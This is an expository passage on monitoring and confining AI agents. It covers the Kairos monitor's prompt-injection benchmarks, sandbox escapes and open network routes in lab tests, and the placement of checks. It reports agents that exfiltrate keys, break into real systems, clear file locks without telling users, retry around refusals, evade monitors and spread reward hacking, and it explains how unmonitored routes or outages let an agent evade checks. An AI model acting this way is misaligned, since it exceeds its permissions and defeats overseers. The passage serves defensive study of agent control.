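Hempel and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds an online guide while setting up a repository. One step in the guide is to install a script that runs before every commit (a saved version of the agent's work). The policy cannot establish that the script is safe because it comes from an untrusted page, but many legitimate projects use such scripts. Kairos therefore stages the file and lets the agent continue.

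When the agent makes a commit, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside server. The policy denies that request. The oracle now has evidence of what the script does, so it discards the staged file. A monitor that had to decide immediately would have either blocked a common kind of setup or left a harmful script in the repository.

Kairos is a monitor that can suppress an action and insert it later. It must decide what to do with the held effects before anything that depends on them leaves the machine, and by the end of the task at the latest. The prototype can hold only one group of effects at a time, so it must decide on that group when another doubtful effect arises.

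If the oracle refuses an effect, Kairos discards the staged files and stalled requests that belong to it. Kairos can't erase the agent's memory of them, so it sends the agent a notice that the effect never took place. Otherwise the agent might continue as if, for example, a message it tried to send had arrived.

### Three guarantees and what they assume

Kairos gives three guarantees of confinement, which hold however the agent behaves and however the monitor decides:

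- Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- No effect that the monitor refuses ever becomes visible outside.

They depend on three assumptions. The first is that the monitored channels are the only ones. The second is that the company running the agent's model does not collude with an attacker. This assumption is necessary because Kairos logs requests to the model but always lets them through. The third is that the host computer and the monitor work correctly and that nobody has tampered with them.

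The third assumption covers a lot of software, because the prototype relies on an open-source proxy, a program that runs virtual machines, and features of the Linux kernel, which is far larger than seL4. If the first assumption holds, Kairos is always invoked, as Anderson required, but nobody has verified everything it depends on. Hempel and colleagues also exclude escapes from the virtual machine, covert channels such as timing, and harm from the text of the agent's answer. A refusal notice can also reveal something to the agent, as with the proxies that Chinaei studied.

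### Results on three sets of attacks

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Their main benchmark, AgentDojo, simulates four groups of applications, including banking and a workplace chat service. It has 97 tasks and 629 attacks. With GPT-4.1 as both agent and oracle, the results were as follows:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
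|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Repeating the user's task after untrusted text | 44.6% | 87.6% | 63.7% |
| A classifier that looks for injected instructions | 9.5% | 40.1% | 24.0% |
| Progent, which derives limits on tool calls from the task | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL, which fixes a program before reading untrusted data | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

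Only CaMeL stopped more attacks than Kairos, but it completed less than half as many ordinary tasks. Kairos completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the undefended agent, but the researchers ran each configuration only once, so the difference may be chance.

In a strict setting, the monitor refused everything the policy would otherwise have deferred. The attack success rate stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of the ordinary tasks. The policy therefore provided most of the security on this benchmark, and deferral let the agent complete more of the ordinary tasks. In runs without attacks, the policy released 83% of effects without consulting the oracle, and the oracle refused only one of the rest.

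AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks, was harder for Kairos. Attack success fell from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 55.5% to 37.1%. The agent often needed the result of an effect that the monitor was holding. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usual success rate, compared with 62% for tasks that continued past two or more. Task success could fall further for coding agents that work for hours.

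The researchers also used AutoDojo, in which a language model rewrites each attack over six rounds to get past the defence. These attacks succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful ones targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the oracle treated the attacker's text as what the user wanted. The attacking model received only the result of each attempt, success or failure, and an attacker that knew the oracle's design would probably do better.

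Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.15 milliseconds to each network request. The oracle increased the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack.

The attack tests, unlike the timing tests, did not use the real file and network channels. The benchmarks only simulate their tools, so an adapter turned each tool call into an event for the monitor. This gave the monitor the tool name and arguments for every call, and the policy stated which argument held the destination. At the edge of a real virtual machine, the monitor would receive only file operations and network requests. The 2.7% figure shows that the decision method works well with good information, but the success rate at a real edge is still unknown.

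### Why complete mediation does not make decisions right

Hempel and colleagues separate confinement, which ensures that every effect waits for the monitor, from authorisation, which determines the effects the monitor releases. For authorisation, they assume that the agent may follow an attacker's instructions but doesn't deliberately disguise the values it sends.

A hostile agent could break this assumption by encoding a key before sending it. When the monitor's text comparison for trusted addresses misses a match, the monitor defers a harmless request, which only delays it, but when the comparison for keys misses a match, the monitor may release the key. The policy still limits where the key can go, because it releases such a request automatically only if the destination came from a trusted source. But the coding agent's team is presumably a trusted destination, and the operator does not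 want the keys in its inboxes either.

An agent can also do harm without disguising anything. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and a hidden instruction makes it pay the same bill twice. The payee is in the user's task and the payment contains no secrets, so the second payment would pass Kairos's checks unless the operator had written a rule against it.

### Proofs about permitted but injected actions

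Two papers from November 2026 examine such cases with computer-checked proofs. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) lists complete mediation among seven assumptions and proves that an agent can still leak data when all seven hold. In the paper's model, a trusted planner fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Every tool call and every read of untrusted content passes through a monitor, but hidden instructions can still make the agent request extra calls.

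Dongol compares this agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys hidden instructions. The agent is secure if the reference agent could also produce each of its leaks. Under this definition, an assistant whose job is to send its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting is secure, because a genuine request would get the same reply.

One insecure design asks the user to approve a reply and then lets the agent send any one message. A hidden instruction can make the agent use that approval to send private data instead. The monitor allows this because the approval is valid, then blocks the reply the user wanted because the approval has been used. If the user approves the exact message, the agent can send only approved replies, although an observer who times them may still learn whether the private data matches one.

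The other paper, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), covers harmful actions that need not leak anything. Let T(*r*) be the trusted inputs in a run *r*, and TE(*r*) the sequence of its trusted inputs and effects. Suppose two runs *r* and *r*′ have T(*r*) = T(*r*′) but TE(*r*) ≠ TE(*r*′). Then something other than the trusted inputs, usually the attacker's text, changed what the agent did. The agent has relative integrity if, for every such run *r*, the reference agent has a run from a matching starting point with the sequence TE(*r*).

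Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice contains an instruction to pay someone called Mallory as well as Bob, an agent that obeys fails the test, because no invoice could make the reference agent pay twice. If the instruction is to pay Mallory instead of Bob, an agent that obeys passes, even though it pays the wrong person. The plan takes the payee from the invoice, so the reference agent would also pay Mallory if the invoice named Mallory as the payee.

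Dongol's models include several cases in which the monitor permits each step:

- A monitor allows payments only to the user's known billers. This stops payments to strangers, but a hidden instruction can still cause a second payment to a known biller.
- A monitor allows requests to only one web address. A hidden instruction can make the agent visit that address when the plan does not call for it.
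- A programming assistant needs approval to run commands but not to edit files. One of those files contains the setting that turns approval off. A real flaw in GitHub Copilot had this form, and the remedy is to keep the setting out of the agent's reach.

Dongol also proves that a stricter design works. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor withdraws every tool that a hidden instruction could call for the rest of the session. The proof covers every plan and every choice of when the model obeys hidden instructions, as long as that choice does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers and each hidden instruction causes only one call. The coding agent's policy is similar, but it withdraws mail after the agent reads a secret. Both designs can block legitimate work. For example, an agent that loses its payment tool when it opens an invoice cannot pay the invoice.

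These results don't apply directly to the coding agent, because its model chooses each step as it goes and there is no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. That freedom probably makes permitted but harmful actions easier, since the agent has fewer limits on what it can request.

### Whether a sandbox makes close monitoring unnecessary

Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that if each copy of an agent has a sandbox with only the files it needs, "you don't need to closely monitor the agent's actions". The user can then wait for the result and delete that copy if the result is bad. The author had tried approving Claude Code's commands one at a time, but often did not understand them and soon gave blanket permission for many.

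The article still requires checks before the work has any effect outside the sandbox. An experienced programmer reviews the changes, automatic tests run, and the company may release the new code to 1% of users first. This resembles complete mediation with very few events to check, because everything stays in the sandbox until someone accepts it. It suits a task such as rewriting part of a program, where the only effect is a set of changes that can wait for review.

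The coding agent, however, has to log in to an outside service and send email. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) note that isolating a whole agent also confines its useful effects. They expect users to quickly disable a sandbox without network access. Kairos's strict setting suggests how much usefulness an agent can lose when a monitor refuses every doubtful effect.

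An opening that lets a sandboxed agent do real work can also let harm through. In an example from Adam and colleagues, a user asks an agent to start a new project by copying a configuration file from an older one, then asks it to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a private key, so the two steps together make the key public. Adam and colleagues saw Claude 4.5 Haiku do this. The user had asked for both steps, and a sandbox that permits connections to GitHub would not stop either. Kairos compares text, so it might miss the key too, because Git normally compresses files before sending them.

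Adam and colleagues propose putting a small sandbox around each effect inside a tool's code, with limits that depend on the particular call. For example, a tool could write to the workspace during one call and only to temporary files during another. Another program analyses the tool's code to confirm that every effect has a sandbox. This design gives a monitor more context than it has at the edge of a virtual machine, but tool developers have to add the sandboxes. The researchers have tried a prototype on one real tool server.

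A reader of the Understanding AI article also objected that a sandbox works only if the agent cannot hack its way out. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had hacked their way out of one during a test. According to Anthropic, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw to leave an isolated environment and then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets.

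### Test environments with an open route

The models in the four Anthropic incidents described earlier didn't need to break out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the environments, had left a route to the internet open. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access. Neither company knew about the open route until Anthropic reviewed its tests.

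These tests did not use Kairos, but they depended on the same assumption, that no other channel exists. Because everyone believed that nothing could leave, nobody had put a monitor on the route that would have blocked the attacks. Anthropic later wrote that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The same post also mentions the OpenAI incident and one from the UK AI Security Institute's own testing. A different kind of failure lay behind each case:

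| Where the incident occurred | How the models reached the internet | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | Through a route that nobody knew was open | The assumption that no other channel exists |
| OpenAI's test | Through an unknown flaw in the sandbox | The isolation itself |
| A test by the UK AI Security Institute | Through access that the testers had deliberately given | Authorisation: the model took actions that nobody had approved |

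Anthropic's tests ran long enough that an agent was likely to find any open route. Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours, and the prompts did not limit where the agent could look for the hidden information it had to retrieve. One model could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application.

The false statement about internet access made matters worse. Claude Mythos 5 recognised early on that publishing its malicious package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the fictional target had the same name.

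In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It changed this view in September, after restarting the models from points in the original runs with altered evidence. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, though it found no attempt to hide evidence.

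In a simulated test where the task could not be solved inside the permitted area, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. An operator therefore cannot count on an agent to stay inside a boundary that has a gap. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

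The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, since the same partner built all four. A company that relies on a sandbox may not have built it and may not know how it is configured. Anthropic now asks outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow several rules:

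- By default, the only outside connection goes to the model, and the access keys for it stay outside the sandbox.
- Testers confirm this configuration before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluations begin, the model itself looks for weaknesses and tries to escape, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- A monitor watches each run and ends it if the agent leaves the permitted area.
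- The prompt tells the agent not to use the internet instead of claiming that there is no internet.

Anthropic also searched its recent internal evaluations for similar problems. In tests that used its own sandbox software, it found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a break-in outside the sandbox. Such mistakes may therefore be more common than escapes, and they are easier to find. Trying to open an outside connection before each run would probably have revealed the open route in Anthropic's tests, but it could not have revealed the flaw that OpenAI's models exploited.

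## What partial coverage is worth against mistakes, workarounds and evasion

The value of an incomplete monitor depends on why the agent would do harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons: honest mistakes, overeagerness (serving the user's goal by means the user would not approve), hidden instructions, and a model with goals of its own. For an incomplete monitor, these reduce to three kinds of agent: those that make mistakes regardless of the monitor, those that try something else when the monitor blocks an action, and those that deliberately avoid the monitor.

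### The same monitor against three kinds of agent

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions. The monitor covers 95% of them, and it recognises and blocks 90% of those it covers. All the numbers in this example are invented. If the harmful actions are random mistakes, the monitor stops

0.95 × 0.90 × 1,000 = 855.

Of the other 145, 50 take an uncovered route and 95 pass the monitor unrecognised.

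Coverage here means the share of harmful actions that are monitored, which can differ greatly from the share of all actions that are monitored. An agent might make only 5% of its tool calls through an unmonitored shell but half of its harmful mistakes there. The monitor would then stop only 450 harmful mistakes.

An agent that avoids the monitor can send all 1,000 actions through the unmonitored route, so the monitor stops none. More generally, let *p*ᵣ be the share of mistakes that take route *r*, and *d*ᵣ the chance that the monitor stops a harmful action on that route. The share of random mistakes stopped is the weighted average Σ *p*ᵣ*d*ᵣ. If an agent knows the routes and picks the least guarded one, the share stopped is the smallest *d*ᵣ, which is zero if any route is unmonitored.

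The agent that is only trying to finish its task falls between these two. Suppose it starts like the first agent but, after half of the monitor's refusals, tries once more by another route. With an open route available, that attempt succeeds. The table shows how many of the 1,000 harmful actions the monitor stops permanently, and how that number changes if the operator improves either detection or coverage.

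| Kind of agent | 95% coverage, 90% detection | 95% coverage, 95% detection | 100% coverage, 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes random mistakes | 855 | 903 | 900 |
| Tries another route after half its refusals | 428 | 451 | 855 |
| Knows the open route and uses it | 0 | 0 | 900 |

Better detection and full coverage help about equally against random mistakes, but full coverage helps far more against an agent that looks for workarounds or tries to evade oversight.

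The last column overstates how well the monitor works, because it assumes that the evading agent tries only once and cannot disguise what it does. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, an agent that makes up to three attempts succeeds 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³).

Serious evasion is uncommon in ordinary use, but it does happen. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe cases of monitor evasion in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

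### Agents that only want to finish the task

When a write through Gemini CLI's file tool failed, the model usually made the edit through the shell instead. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested how common this behaviour is. The study cut 100 real coding sessions off partway and had a language model continue each one, playing both the user and the computer. The agent then had to edit a particular file, but the write failed because the file was read-only.

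Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro each tried to remove the protection or get around it in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. They tended to treat it as a fault to repair. In one session, GPT-5.6 Terra recognised that someone had set a special flag to lock the file, cleared the flag and never told the user.

The agents may not have realised that anyone objected, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped their workarounds completely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, it called the rule a hard constraint and then looked for a way around it. Because a model simulated the computer, these results show what agents attempt, not how often they would succeed. They also suggest that a clear rule is a simple and effective remedy for most of these workarounds,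 though not for all models.

Agents persist even when there is no gap to exploit. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents under restrictions that the operating system enforced on every process. The strictest level limited network access, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, the agents gave up early in 2.7% of runs, versus 2.4% without restrictions. In 200 restricted runs of one agent, the researchers attributed nearly all the extra cost to workarounds, such as building a tool from source code after the network policy blocked the usual download.

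Those workarounds complied with the policy, and they are part of what makes agents useful. But an agent that looks for another way to download a tool may find an unmonitored way as easily as a permitted one. Unmonitored routes therefore matter even if the agent isn't trying to escape oversight.

The 2026 survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reaches a similar conclusion, based on an experiment in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026). The survey rates the certainty of this evidence as very low, and the experiment's two small models completed at most 21% of the tasks in which the system had refused an action. The experiment is more useful as a warning about design. If its checker rejected three proposals in a row, the system accepted the third so that the conversation could continue, which meant that a model could get past the check just by persisting.

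A refusal can be ambiguous. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interviewee described refusing several requests, only for the agent to continue with another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent was still respecting the intended limit. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that every refusal state who or what refused and that the action did not take place, but adds that this wording can only discourage workarounds, not prevent them.

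Claude Code's auto mode instructs the agent not to work around a refusal. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands the decision to the user. This limits repeated attempts only on routes the monitor covers, because attempts on other routes produce no refusals to count.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example in which the checks also covered the agent's workaround. After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. A check on the internal drive alone would have missed the second attempt.

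### Finding the points that every route must pass

To decide where to put the checks, an operator can draw a graph of the routes from the agent to an effect. Suppose the coding agent has four ways to send something:

| Way of sending | Points on the route |
|---|---|
| The mail tool | Mail tool, network exit |
| A script that contacts the mail server | Shell, network exit |
| A script that uploads to a website | Shell, network exit |
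| A message left for a mail program outside the sandbox | Shell, shared folder |

A cut is a set of points that includes at least one point on every route. The network exit and the shared folder form a cut, and so do the mail tool and the shell. No single point is enough, because the first and last routes have no point in common. By Menger's theorem, a classical result about graphs, the number of points in the smallest cut equals the largest number of routes no two of which share a point.

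A monitor on a cut covers every send, however many commands and system calls come before it, but a monitor that omits one point of the cut may leave a whole route open, even if it checks thousands of other actions. The choice of cut also matters because a monitor at the shell has to evaluate each command before the command runs, while a monitor at the network exit and the folder can evaluate the message itself, if it can read the content. The coding agent's policy needs a second cut between the secrets file and the agent, because the monitor has to detect every read.

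In *Automating Security Mediation Placement*, King, Jha and colleagues (2010) used this idea to place security checks in Java programs. The programmer marks where sensitive information enters the program and where it could leave. Their tool draws a graph linking each value to the values it can affect. They proved that a set of checks resolves all the forbidden flows exactly when it cuts every path from an entry to an exit, so the tool looks for the smallest cut.

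| Program | Possible places for a check | Places in the smallest cut |
|---|---|---|
| JES | 5,492 | 3 |
| Java Card Purse | 11,540 | 8 |
| tinySQL | 14,735 | 10 |
| WeirdX | 133,356 | 176 |

King and colleagues also removed the checks from four programs that already had them and let the tool suggest new ones. More than 80% of its suggestions resembled the original programmers' choices. The others differed mostly because the tool used as few checks as possible, while the programmers had used more, which allowed finer distinctions. The smallest set of checks is therefore not always the best, and the tool lets programmers rule out unsuitable places for them.

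*A Cut Principle for Information Flow* (2014) shows that a limit on what information gets through a cut also holds for everything beyond it, so an operator does not have to repeat the check further along the route. Encrypting a secret at the cut does not count as such a limit, since someone beyond the cut may have the key.

The graph is hard to draw for an agent because the agent writes new programs as it works, whereas King and colleagues could derive theirs from a program's source code. An operator can make the graph manageable by isolating the agent so that only a few known routes remain.

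In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead build the graph while the agent works and compute a smallest cut before each tool call. Their system cannot undo earlier calls, so it can only block or change the next one. The guarantee covers only the influences the graph represents, and the version they tested relaxes it by sometimes allowing a call that the cut would block. In their tests, most of the security gain came from a separate check that the user's request authorised the effect.

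If an operator can watch only one point at a time, it helps to choose that point at random. *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* analyses an inspector who picks a link in a network and an evader who picks a path. Suppose it takes two points to cover every path, and an inspection detects a passing evader 90% of the time. An inspector who chooses between the two points at random catches the evader 45% of the time. A fixed inspection at either point would catch no evader who knew about it. The 45% figure assumes that the agent makes only one attempt and cannot find out which point the operator is watching.

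### What random audits catch

An operator can also review a random sample of actions after they happen. If a reviewer checks each action with probability *a* and recognises every harmful action in the sample, the chance of catching at least one of *k* harmful actions is

1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ.

In a hypothetical case, a reviewer checking 5% of actions has a 64% chance of catching at least one of 20 harmful actions, but only a 5% chance of catching a harmful action if there is just one. The chance of catching at least one reaches 95% when there are 59 harmful actions. If the reviewer recognises only 90% of the harmful actions in the sample, the chance of catching at least one of 20 falls to 60%.

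The 64% is less reassuring than it sounds because the reviewer checks, on average, only one of the 20 harmful actions. A review can prevent harm only if it finishes before the effect becomes irreversible. Random audits are therefore a good way to reveal repeated behavior, but they are unlikely to stop a single serious act.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer selects each action independently. Reviewers often read whole runs instead, since a single action may mean little on its own. If they read 5% of runs in full, they have a 64% chance of catching at least one of 20 harmful actions spread over 20 runs, but a 5% chance if all 20 are in the same run.

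Harmful actions can cluster across agents too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions told agents not to write code just to pass that test and to report a task they could not complete. Most experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

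When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where no label marked a cheat as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

An operator therefore cannot treat 20 agents in a team as 20 independent risks. If cheating is concentrated in one team, an audit that reads the complete records of 5% of teams has only a 5% chance of selecting that team. Sampling some agents from every team would be better. Missing the first cheat also does more harm. If six teammates with the same faulty test saw an accepted cheat and copied it at Vaid's 94% rate, they would add between five and six cheats on average.

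Blocking a harmful action may not be enough if other agents can still read the attempt. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had accepted.

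These rates depend on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

### What full coverage costs

Full coverage slows agents down, especially when the policy is strict. On the 82 solvable tasks that Davidovich and colleagues studied, the strictest restrictions reduced the success rate from 72.5% to 65.1%. Successful runs took 13% more time and 26% more tokens than comparable unrestricted runs. Another seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy prohibited.

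Of the 82 tasks, 32 accounted for 83.5% of the additional failures. The benchmark's own solutions to these tasks no longer worked under the restrictions. They still worked for the other 50 tasks, where the agents' success rate hardly changed. An operator can therefore predict many of the additional failures by running known solutions under a new policy before applying it to agents.

Checking each action with a language model also takes more computation. In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, adding a planner and a checker multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8. Claude Code's auto mode limits this overhead by skipping its classifier for file reads and for edits inside the project. The agent could therefore read the secrets file without the classifier checking the action first, although the read would be in the session history when the classifier later checked a message.

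False refusals matter more when harmful actions are rare. Anthropic found that auto mode's classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless calls and missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful. At these rates, the classifier would stop 83 harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones. Its fast first stage alone would stop 93 harmful actions but about 8,500 harmless ones. In auto mode, a false refusal usually leads to only one retry, so 400 may be acceptable.

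Asking a human to approve everything can make detection worse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while a classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

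Checking more actions can therefore stop fewer mistakes. If a tired reviewer checks all of 1,000 harmful actions and catches 5%, the reviewer stops 50. A fresher reviewer who checks only half of them and catches 17% of those stops 85. This example applies to random mistakes, but an agent that knew which half the reviewer skipped could avoid review altogether.

A monitor that every action must pass through is also a single point of failure. If it is down 0.1% of the time, agents that run around the clock must either stop or act unchecked for almost nine hours a year. If they act unchecked, a random mistake has only a one in a thousand chance of happening during an outage, but an agent trying to evade the monitor could wait for an outage to act.

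A second monitor reduces this risk if it fails for different reasons than the first. Two copies of the same language model would probably miss many of the same actions, and two monitors on the same server would both stop working if that server failed. It is safer to combine different methods at different cuts, such as a classifier that reviews tool calls and fixed rules at the network exit.
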